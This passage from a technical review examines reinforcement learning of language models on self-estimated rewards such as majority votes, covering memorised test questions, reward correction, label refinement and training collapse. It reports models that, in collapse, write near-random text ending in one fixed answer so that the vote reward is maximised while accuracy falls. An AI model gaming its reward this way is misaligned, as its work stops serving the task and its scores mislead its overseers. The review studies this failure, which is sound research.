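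Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those solutions and in 28.0% of the others. Training on any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

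Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and often hurt them. Shao and colleagues also tested TTRL on ten models, and found that it consistently improved the Qwen models but often didn't improve the others. A self-estimated reward can therefore appear informative on Qwen even when much of the improvement would have come from any reward.

### Has Qwen seen the test questions?

Wu and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help Qwen recall answers it has memorised. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed 20.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, but none on AIME 2025 or a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which were both too recent to be in its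 training data.

Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps to test rewards on problems that no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the reward measured how close its answer was to the true value. Random rewards and rewards based on wrong majority answers gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step ones. Rewards that favoured wrong answers made performance collapse.

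The evidence that Qwen memorised test questions is strong, but the arithmetic experiment does not show that memorisation explains the gains from random rewards. Long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new. Writing code that the model can't run may help less with such sums, and the experiment also used a graded reward instead of the usual 1 or 0. New competition problems make a fairer test. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the uninformative rewards and the majority vote changed accuracy on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the answer key did clearly better. On AIME 2024, wrong labels and coin flips each added 10.2 points, and the key added 15.3. The smaller gains from uninformative rewards on the newer test fit the memorisation explanation, although each test has only 30 problems.

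Prompt formatting also accounts for part of the gains. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model scores much higher on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to the score it already reached without the template.

In later work, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the shift towards memorised answers to particular layers of the network, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

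These results weaken much of the evidence for self-estimated rewards, because many of the experiments tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. A gain in that setting is little evidence for a self-estimated reward unless it is compared with gains from random or format rewards, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did for RENT. Gains on Llama models, or on problems written after the model's training data was collected, are better evidence.

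### Correcting the rewards with known error rates

If the error rates are known, a trainer can rescale the rewards so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \delta_{\mathrm{FP}}}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 30%, $J$ is 0.5, so a reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.4. A correct rollout then earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. rDPO applies the same idea to preference pairs.

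This rescaling has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which undoes it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction of $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ still cancels there, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. If all prompts share a single pair of error rates, the correction therefore gives the reward more weight relative to the drift penalty but can't change which rollouts the update favours.

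The correction improved accuracy in nearly all of the tests. El Mansouri and colleagues first trained small models on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO and artificial noise. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, Qwen3-0.6B reached 48.4% without the correction and 56.3% with it, compared with 74.3% on clean rewards. Llama-3.2-1B, trained with milder noise, reached 71.0% with the correction, higher than its 65.7% on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that this model benefited from larger steps. A clean run with a higher learning rate would have tested this.

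They then used existing reward models as graders and estimated their error rates. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where the grader had a false-positive rate of 53%, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

The results for ordinary GRPO are hard to trust. With one grader, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% without a correction, 72.8% with rescaled rewards alone and 79.1% with the full method. El Mansouri and colleagues take the 72.8% score as proof that both parts of the correction are necessary. But by their own argument, rescaling alone leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the 3.7-point drop from the uncorrected score is probably due to chance, and it is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the full method.

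The method needs true labels to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data, about 1,494 problems for GSM8K, and altered half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. These artificial mistakes may be easier to detect than a model's own, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low. The number of labelled examples needed grows as $1/J^2$, so estimation takes the most labels for the graders that most need correcting.

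When rewards come from a vote, using average error rates has the same weakness as in rDPO. Dividing by a positive average $J$ strengthens the update on every prompt, including those where the vote pushes the model away from the truth. In Zhu and Kang's test of PGFC, even the true average rates did not help when the errors depended on the question.

### Replacing labels that look wrong

Yang and colleagues try to repair individual labels during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), starts with a supplied label for every problem, some of them wrong, and trains on those labels for several passes through the data. For each problem, it records the majority answer in each pass and the share of rollouts that gave it. It then replaces the supplied label with the current majority answer if two conditions hold:

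- A straight line fitted to the recorded shares rises by more than a threshold, 0.05 per pass in the best-performing setting.
- The current majority answer is also the one that has won most often in past passes.

Suppose the supplied label for the running example is 631, but the most common answer in five successive passes is 621, with shares of 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625. The slope fitted to these shares is 0.0875, so OLR changes the label to 621.

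The method relies on a pattern in early training. When half of the labels were wrong, the majority answer became correct more often on mislabelled problems as well as on correctly labelled ones, and the two groups diverged only later. Yang and colleagues explain this by the parameters that the problems share. In their model, the correct answer gains on the wrong label of a mislabelled problem as long as

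$$\gamma\,(1-n)\,G_c > n\,G_n.$$

Here $n$ is the share of mislabelled problems, $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning the right answer to one problem helps with another. If $G_c = G_n$, training tolerates up to 20% mislabelled problems when $\gamma = 0.25$ and up to 50% when $\gamma = 1$.

Yang and colleagues tested OLR on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 mathematics problems. They replaced some correct labels with wrong answers that the model produced (active) and others with strings it was unlikely to produce (inactive). The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model averaged 24.8%.

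| Share of wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Active errors did little more damage than inactive ones at 50% and 70%, but at 90% they left the model worse than before training. OLR helped in every case, though it scored higher with 50% active errors than with 30%, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. TTRL, which ignores the supplied labels, reached 36.9% on the same problems. With half of the labels wrong, GRPO scored slightly lower than that, and OLR scored five points higher when the errors were active. A trainer that can find the errors can therefore get information from a half-wrong set of labels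 that voting alone doesn't provide.

At 50% active errors, more than 90% of the majority answers that OLR selected were correct, compared with under 70% of those it did not select. This accuracy depends on the supplied labels. Until OLR replaces a label, a majority answer that differs from it earns no reward on that problem. If the answer becomes more common anyway, the increase must come from what the model learned on other problems, which is some evidence that the answer is right. In vote-based training, the majority answer earns the reward from the start, so its share tends to rise whether it is right or wrong. The slope is therefore weak evidence of correctness, and a wrong answer that stays in the majority meets both conditions.

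Yang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the policy initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label. This assumption fails under population-majority bias, where the wrong label is the policy's most probable answer.

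## What happens when a model keeps training on its own estimates?

When a model starts training on its own reward estimates, its accuracy usually rises. If it trains on enough problems for enough steps, its accuracy then falls, sometimes to almost zero, while the self-estimated reward approaches its maximum.

### Early gains

TTRL raised the accuracy of all five models below on every mathematics benchmark that Zuo and colleagues trained and tested them on.

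| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% |

On GPQA, the accuracy of the same five models changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points.

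Part of the smallest model's gain probably came from learning to finish its answers. Before training, it solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so weak mathematical ability can't explain most of its errors on the easy ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training on the easiest problems alone cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

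This explanation fits less well for models that have already had extensive post-training. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, an open reasoning model, improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024 with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

Training also raised accuracy above what the model would have reached by always giving the untrained model's majority answer. On AMC, single rollouts from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged more than 20 points higher than a 16-rollout majority vote before training. The majority answer to some problems must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training.

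### Later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues used the same kind of reward in a method called Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), but tested the model on questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and measured its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With each collection, SRT at its peak roughly doubled the model's accuracy from before the training. When the model trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or on 919 older AIME problems, its peak accuracy was about as high as with true labels.

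The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the level eventually reached with true labels, and then fell sharply. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, well before the end of the first pass through the data. On MATH, the same decline began only after more than two passes.

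When the model collapsed, the vote reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy maximizes the reward because its rollouts always agree.

They also tried freezing the labels at the untrained model's majority answers. Training then remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT. Because the frozen labels differ between problems, giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns the full reward. Over a long run, this stability seems to make up for the worse single-step update that Wilson and colleagues found with older labels.

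### How the majority answer takes over

Suppose a policy gives the wrong answer 631 with probability 0.40, more than any other answer, and 631 wins every vote. He and colleagues calculate what happens if each update fully maximises the vote reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the policy before that update. By the closed form from which DPO starts, the update multiplies the probability of every response ending in 631 by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling cancels in the odds. With $p_k$ as the probability of 631 after $k$ updates,

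$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, each update multiplies the odds of answering 631 by 2.72, so the probability of 631 rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula does not depend on the correct answer. In the limit, the policy always answers 631, and the solutions that end in 631 keep their original probabilities relative to one another.

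Shafayat and colleagues built SRT partly on earlier work by Audrey Huang and colleagues. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) described self-improvement as sharpening, in which training moves probability towards responses that are already likely.

The odds keep multiplying only if the reference model moves with the policy. If the reference stayed fixed and 631 kept winning, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ would still give 631 a probability of 0.64. This makes little difference in practice, because trainers use a very small penalty or none. At $\beta = 0.005$, a single idealised update would multiply the odds by $e^{200}$.

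Real updates cover only part of the distance to the idealised policy, so He and colleagues assume that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of it, and that the same answer wins every vote. Their theorem shows that, under these assumptions, the probability of that answer converges to 1.

### Does the majority stay the same?

He and colleagues tested the second assumption on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answer never changed on any of the four, and its share of the rollouts rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. But their main experiments used eight rollouts. An answer with a 13% share appears about once in eight rollouts on average, so another answer can easily win the vote.

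When a model trains on many problems, the answer that wins the vote on a given problem can change. If the winners never changed, label accuracy would stay constant, and the model's accuracy on the training problems would settle at that of the initial vote. TTRL's accuracy finished well above that level. But when He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on DAPO, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero within 200 steps. Almost every rollout was then rewarded for a wrong answer, even on problems where the initial vote had been right.

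The theorem therefore explains why a policy becomes certain, but not the best or worst results of training on many problems. Both require winning answers to change, which a theory of one problem in isolation can't explain.

He and colleagues extend the argument to most confidence scores with a proof sketch that assumes a more probable response always earns a higher reward. This assumption does not hold for the mean log-probability when responses differ in length, so padding can raise that score.

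### The rise and fall of one small model

He and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO, using 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and no divergence penalty. Early in training, models trained on the vote reward were at least as accurate on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC as models trained on true labels. Later, the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

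The training settings strongly affected how soon the model collapsed. With 64 small updates per batch, most of them using rollouts from an outdated policy, it collapsed within 20 steps. A divergence penalty of $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, and a higher sampling temperature delayed it but lowered the peak. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes through the data.

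Training collapsed sooner with more rollouts. Runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger votes made training steadier, but they trained on only 83 problems.

A likely contributor is that GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts that all give the same answer. If the leading answer has a probability of 90%, eight rollouts all agree on it 43% of the time, but 32 rollouts do so only 3% of the time. Small groups therefore often produce no update on a nearly settled problem, while large groups keep pushing the leading answer's probability towards 100%.

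He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind. That fits their runs on this model, but not every run in the paper. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout training on DAPO. Longer training might still have led to collapse.

He and colleagues trained the same small model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using mean log-probability as the reward. The model's most probable response changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model's initial answer more probable. Whether an answer improved depended largely on whether the highest-reward rollout was usually correct.

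Training on one problem could still help with another. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong and trained the model on each of them alone. Each time, the model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. But these were the same two problems on which the model had improved when it trained on them directly. The results show that training on errors from unrelated problems can help, but they don't show that this is common.

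### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues then varied the size of the training set from 32 to 16,384 problems, keeping every run at 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the 32-, 128- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds and found the same division.

Training was stable on the small sets despite far more repetition. The model saw each problem 600 times in the set of 32, about 37 times in the set of 512, and little more than once in the set of 16,384. Test-time training on 40 AMC problems did not collapse either, and accuracy also improved on AIME 2024. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model settles on one answer per problem, after which all rollouts agree and the updates stop.

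In the most surprising run, accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved even though the model trained on 32 problems with wrong majority answers. He et al. sampled 64 responses per problem and kept problems on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. The votes taken during training used fewer responses. They were right on one or two of the 32 problems at a few early steps, and always wrong after 100 steps.

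As in the experiments with spurious rewards, we would need a comparison with a random or format reward to tell how much of the improvement came from the votes. But the run shows that wrong labels alone aren't enough to cause collapse.

He and colleagues propose that training on a small set of problems changes the model locally, while training on a large set changes its general behavior. After 600 steps, the divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But the run with 512 problems had collapsed by then, so the larger divergence may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

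### A push that every problem shares

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact explanation, based on the parameters that problems have in common. Imagine $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The policy's log-odds of answering + on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem, with strength $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could be a general preference for a certain number or answer format.

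Let $p$ be the probability of + on one problem. If the trainer takes a vote over three rollouts, the average push of the resulting update on the log-odds is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when + is the more probable answer and negative when − is, so each problem moves towards the answer it already favours. Writing $\langle F\rangle$ for the average push over all problems and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the log-odds change at the rate

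$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

The first term comes from the problem's own parameter, which gets $1/N$ of the training. The second comes from the shared parameter $v$, which every problem updates. $\lambda$ appears twice in the second term because it sets both how strongly the problems affect $v$ and how strongly $v$ affects the problems.

The shared pushes cancel as long as equal numbers of problems favour + and −. If half of the problems favour + with probability 0.6 and the other half favour − with the same probability, the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048. If chance then raises the probability of + by five percentage points on every problem, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. The shared parameter therefore moves further towards +, which increases the imbalance.

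This feedback works only while the model is undecided on the problems, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, training on a problem changes the model less as it becomes more certain of its answer, and a small shared shift fades. The outcome depends on whether the model becomes certain of its separate answers to the problems before the shared shift can overturn them.

To compare the speeds, let $a$ be the log-odds by which each problem favours its own answer and $w$ a small shift common to all. Then

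$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time. Integrating from the initial value $a_0$ to the edge of the undecided range, where $F$ reaches its maximum of about 0.096, shows that the shift grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, with

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a_0)}.$$

If chance starts the shift at size $\delta$, it becomes large enough to change answers when $N$ exceeds about

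$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F_{\max}/F(a_0)\big]}.$$

Training on more problems makes collapse more likely because each problem takes longer to settle, while the shared shift grows just as fast as before. This also gives a reason for the majority answer to change, which the sharpening theorem lacked.

### Testing the critical size

Ding simulated the model with random sampling, votes and small batches. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and problems that start out favouring their answer with 62% probability, the formula gives a critical size of about 510 problems if $\Lambda$ must reach 2.6. That threshold is the value that fits the simulations as a whole. The simulated transition came at 536 problems. Above that size, the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same as guessing.

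Strengthening the shared coupling from $\lambda = 0.035$ to 0.28 lowered the critical size from 5,750 problems to 60, which is close to the predicted $1/\lambda^2$ scaling. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 only doubled the critical size. Problems that started outside the undecided range never changed their answers, even in much longer runs.

These simulations use the same equations as the formula, so they confirm its approximations but don't show that language models follow those equations. Ding chose $\lambda = 0.1$ without measuring it in a language model, so the critical size of 536 may be close to the boundary between 128 and 512 that He and colleagues found only by coincidence.

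Some evidence from language models fits the theory. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of the DAPO problems with the highest agreement among rollouts, collapse came much later, and accuracy kept improving over three passes. That subset still had about 5,800 problems, so the model's greater certainty about them probably mattered more than their smaller number.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) provide more direct evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter out of ten. The answers to most of the questions moved to the same letter, as we would expect from a shared preference. This happened with only 64 questions, which also suggests that 128 is not a generally safe number. Single-letter answers probably make the shared coupling unusually strong.

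The evidence on group size is less favourable. In Ding's simulations, increasing the rollouts per vote from three to 16 raised the critical size from 548 problems to 1,557, whereas He and colleagues found that more rollouts brought collapse sooner. Unlike He and colleagues, however, Ding adjusted the step size so that groups of all sizes learned at a similar speed.

### Removing the shared direction from a small network

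Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with labels, which brought its accuracy to between 82% and 92%, and then trained it on votes of three rollouts.

One version of the network processed the two halves of the input in both orders and took the difference, so swapping the halves always reversed the answer. Taking the difference also cancels any parameter change that pushes all inputs towards the same answer. Ding then added an output bias of adjustable strength, which let training push all inputs the same way again. The table shows how many runs ended with more than three-quarters of the training problems getting the same answer.

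| Network | Runs with nearly uniform answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Weak shared direction restored | 132 of 168 |
| Strong shared direction restored | 335 of 336 |

The zero in the second row is partly built in. If the network answers + to an input, it must answer − to the swapped one, so no reward can make it give the same answer to every input. The increase in the last two rows is stronger evidence, because a bias only allows uniform answers, and the vote rewards still had to push the network towards them. Ding reports how uniform these networks' answers became but not how accurate they remained, and another experiment shows that uniformity and accuracy don't always change together.

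In that experiment, Ding gave the ordinary network a bonus for balancing its answers across each batch. The bonus is $\beta H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of + in the batch, $H$ is the entropy and $\beta$ is now the weight of the bonus. The theory predicts that any $\beta$ above 1/2 stops the shared shift. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs ended with nearly all answers the same, while none of the 24 runs with $\beta$ at 0.5 or more did. Accuracy still fell to about 50%, because the network gave + and − about equally often and with high confidence, but followed a rule unrelated to the task.

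Ding attributes this to other shared directions, which push some groups of problems towards + and others towards −. The bonus doesn't affect these directions because the totals stay balanced. Preventing the most visible form of collapse therefore doesn't protect accuracy, and a monitor that only checks for repeated answers would miss this failure.

Measurements on the network before training predicted collapse poorly. A simulation based on them matched the outcome in 71% of tested conditions, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network had a predicted growth of zero and still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The measurements ranked runs by risk fairly well, but mostly by separating networks with no shared direction from the rest.

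### Exploration as a remedy

Exploration terms reward or preserve variety in a policy's answers. Hwang and Hwang use "collapse" to mean that a policy gives one answer to a problem almost every time, whether or not its accuracy falls. In this report's terms, that is the end point of sharpening on a single problem, and it can happen while accuracy rises.

They first analyse a problem with $n$ possible answers, where each answer's reward is the probability that another rollout agrees with it. A term with coefficient $c$ pulls the policy towards giving all answers equal probability. If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

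$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

With ten answers and $c = 0.2$, the leading answer's probability $M$ stays constant at $M = 0.235$ and $M = 0.765$. If it starts below 23.5%, the policy ends up giving all ten answers equal probability. If it starts above 23.5%, it moves to 76.5%. For any $c$ below 0.1, almost every policy ends with one dominant answer, and for any $c$ above 0.278, every policy spreads out evenly. An even spread is not much of a success, because the policy then doesn't favor the correct answer.

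Raising the sampling temperature only changes the speed of this process. In experiments by He and colleagues, a higher temperature likewise delayed collapse without preventing it. Hwang and Hwang also note that TTRL's divergence penalty of 0.001 is far below the level at which smoothing would have an effect, although the penalty and the smoothing term aren't strictly comparable.

A bonus for rare answers is more practical. Each rollout gets $c$ times the negative logarithm of its answer's share of the group. Consider a group of $G$ rollouts in which all but one give the leading answer. The odd one out loses 1 in vote reward compared with the others but gains $c\log(G-1)$ more in bonus, so it comes out ahead if

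$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}.$$

With eight rollouts, the threshold is 0.514 if the trainer adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the trainer adds it afterward, GRPO has already magnified the difference in vote reward to $G/\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.0. The threshold is then three times as high for a policy that has nearly settled on one answer, and 2.7 times as high for one that still spreads its answers widely.

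Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model gave one answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of the problems where it had not been nearly certain at the start. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, this share was under 2% in all six runs. With the same bonus added after the division, it was 62% to 77%.

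Training raised the average accuracy of a single rollout from 35.4% to 48.1% without the bonus, but only to 36.5% with the bonus and the variety it produced. However, at least one of 32 rollouts was correct on 71.0% of problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it.

Keeping correct answers among the rollouts is useful only if something can pick them out. Hwang and Hwang used a separate reward model to choose the best of 32 rollouts. On this set of problems, the chosen rollout was correct 60.3% of the time for the untrained model, 56.9% after training with the bonus, and 52.6% after training without it, so skipping the training worked best with this selector.

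Exploration also can't correct a wrong majority by itself. Hwang and Hwang prove that, on a single problem, exploration terms that treat all answers alike never change which answers are more probable than others. If the wrong answer 631 starts out more probable than the correct answer 621, it stays more probable, although 621 may still appear in the rollouts.

### From small models to larger ones

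The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and the runs that continued until accuracy collapsed used models with eight billion or fewer. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

Zuo and colleagues argue that TTRL improves with scale because larger models produce more accurate votes. The average gain over four benchmarks was 17.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 23.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version. In the general Qwen2.5 series, it was 14.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 18.7 at 32 billion. The larger model gained more in both series, but the evidence comes from two pairs of Qwen models that trained briefly on small test sets.

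In longer training on DAPO, larger models collapsed sooner. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and that an eight-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps before its three-billion-parameter counterpart. They suggest that a larger model adapts more quickly to errors in the reward. Larger models could gain more at first but collapse earlier if training continues.

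In Ding's theory, a model's size matters only through the strength of the shared coupling and the model's initial certainty. A larger model is probably more certain about a given set of problems, which should make it safer, but developers would probably also train it on harder ones. Nobody has measured how the coupling changes with size. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems comes from one small model, one collection of problems and runs of 600 steps, so a larger model's limit could be much higher or lower.

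## Can the estimates be improved, or their failure detected, without labels?

Researchers have tried to improve the majority vote by scoring the same rollouts more carefully, comparing two versions of the question or the model, and checking answers computationally. These methods add different amounts of information. Rollouts from one policy aren't enough to determine whether its most common answer is wrong, so even a better scoring rule depends on an assumption about which answers tend to be right.

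### SCRL: declining to pick a winner

GRPO gives weak majorities too much influence. If a share $f$ of the rollouts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This advantage is 1 when half of the rollouts agree and 3 when a tenth do. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that answers to hard problems are often scattered, so rollouts that match the majority answer get the largest advantages when that answer is least reliable.

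Their method, SCRL (selective-complementary reinforcement learning), accepts the leading answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the rollouts and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. SCRL also labels some answers as wrong. An answer gets a negative label if fewer than 12.5% of the rollouts give it and those rollouts have at least average token entropy for the prompt. The reward is

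$$r_i = p(a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a] + \big(p(a_i) - 0.125\big)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{N}] - 0.1\,\big(\bar H(a_i) - \bar H\big).$$

Here $p(a_i)$ is the share of rollouts that give answer $a_i$, $\hat a$ is the accepted answer if there is one, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of answers with negative labels. $\bar H(a_i)$ is the mean token entropy of the rollouts that give $a_i$, and $\bar H$ is the mean over all rollouts.

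Suppose 20 rollouts for 563 + 247 − 189 split as in the table. The most common answer, 631, appears in 35% of them, so SCRL doesn't accept it. SCRL gives negative labels to the four answers that appear once if they have high entropy. The table leaves out the entropy term.

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage by vote | Advantage by SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 631 (wrong) | 7 | +1.36 | +0.50 |
| 621 (correct) | 5 | −0.73 | +0.50 |
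| 721 (wrong) | 4 | −0.73 | +0.50 |
| Four other wrong answers | 1 each | −0.73 | −2.00 |

The vote would have trained the policy away from 621, while SCRL raises the probability of all three common answers equally. SCRL no longer protects 621 once the policy is confident. If 90% of rollouts end in 631 and 10% in 621, then 631 passes both tests, and 621 is rare enough to get a negative label.

SCRL also trains on prompts that it leaves unlabeled. If a prompt has neither an accepted answer nor a negative label, only the entropy term remains in the reward. GRPO scales this small term up to advantages of the usual size, so the policy trains on confidence alone.

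With 32 rollouts per vote, SCRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. Most of that difference comes from Minerva, a set of science problems on which TTRL's training collapsed. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain over TTRL was 2.8 points. SCRL also had the higher five-benchmark average on Qwen2.5-3B, 34.7% to 33.1%, but it did worse than TTRL on Minerva. Yan and colleagues explain that correct answers to physics problems can differ in form or precision. This splits the vote, so SCRL often accepts no answer.

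Their ablation on Qwen2.5-3B removes one part of the method at a time.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| SCRL, accepting every leading answer | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| SCRL, no negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| SCRL, negative labels for all rare answers | 3.6% | 39.3% |

Negative labels matter most, and the strict test for accepting an answer helps only on the harder benchmark. But the AIME differences are small, with SCRL ahead of TTRL by fewer than two problems out of 30. SCRL's advantage also depends on the weight of the entropy term. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 64 rollouts, SCRL scored 22.8% on AIME 2025 with a weight of 0.1, but between 18.5% and 19.0% with a weight of 0, 0.2 or 0.5, no better than TTRL's 19.0%. Identifying 0.1 as the best weight required the true answers.

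Yan and colleagues report that the negative labels were almost always right. Nearly all rare answers to a hard problem are wrong, so this accuracy is less impressive than it seems. It would be more useful to know how often the entropy test keeps a rare but correct answer from being labeled negative.

### DARE: rewarding the whole distribution

Du and colleagues do without a winner altogether. Their method, DARE (distribution-aware reward estimation), scores each answer by how many rollouts give it and how confident those rollouts are:

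$$\hat p(a) = \frac{n(a)/u(a)}{\sum_{a'} n(a')/u(a')}, \qquad r(a) = \hat p(a) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{n(a)}{M}\right)\big(1 - u(a)\big).$$

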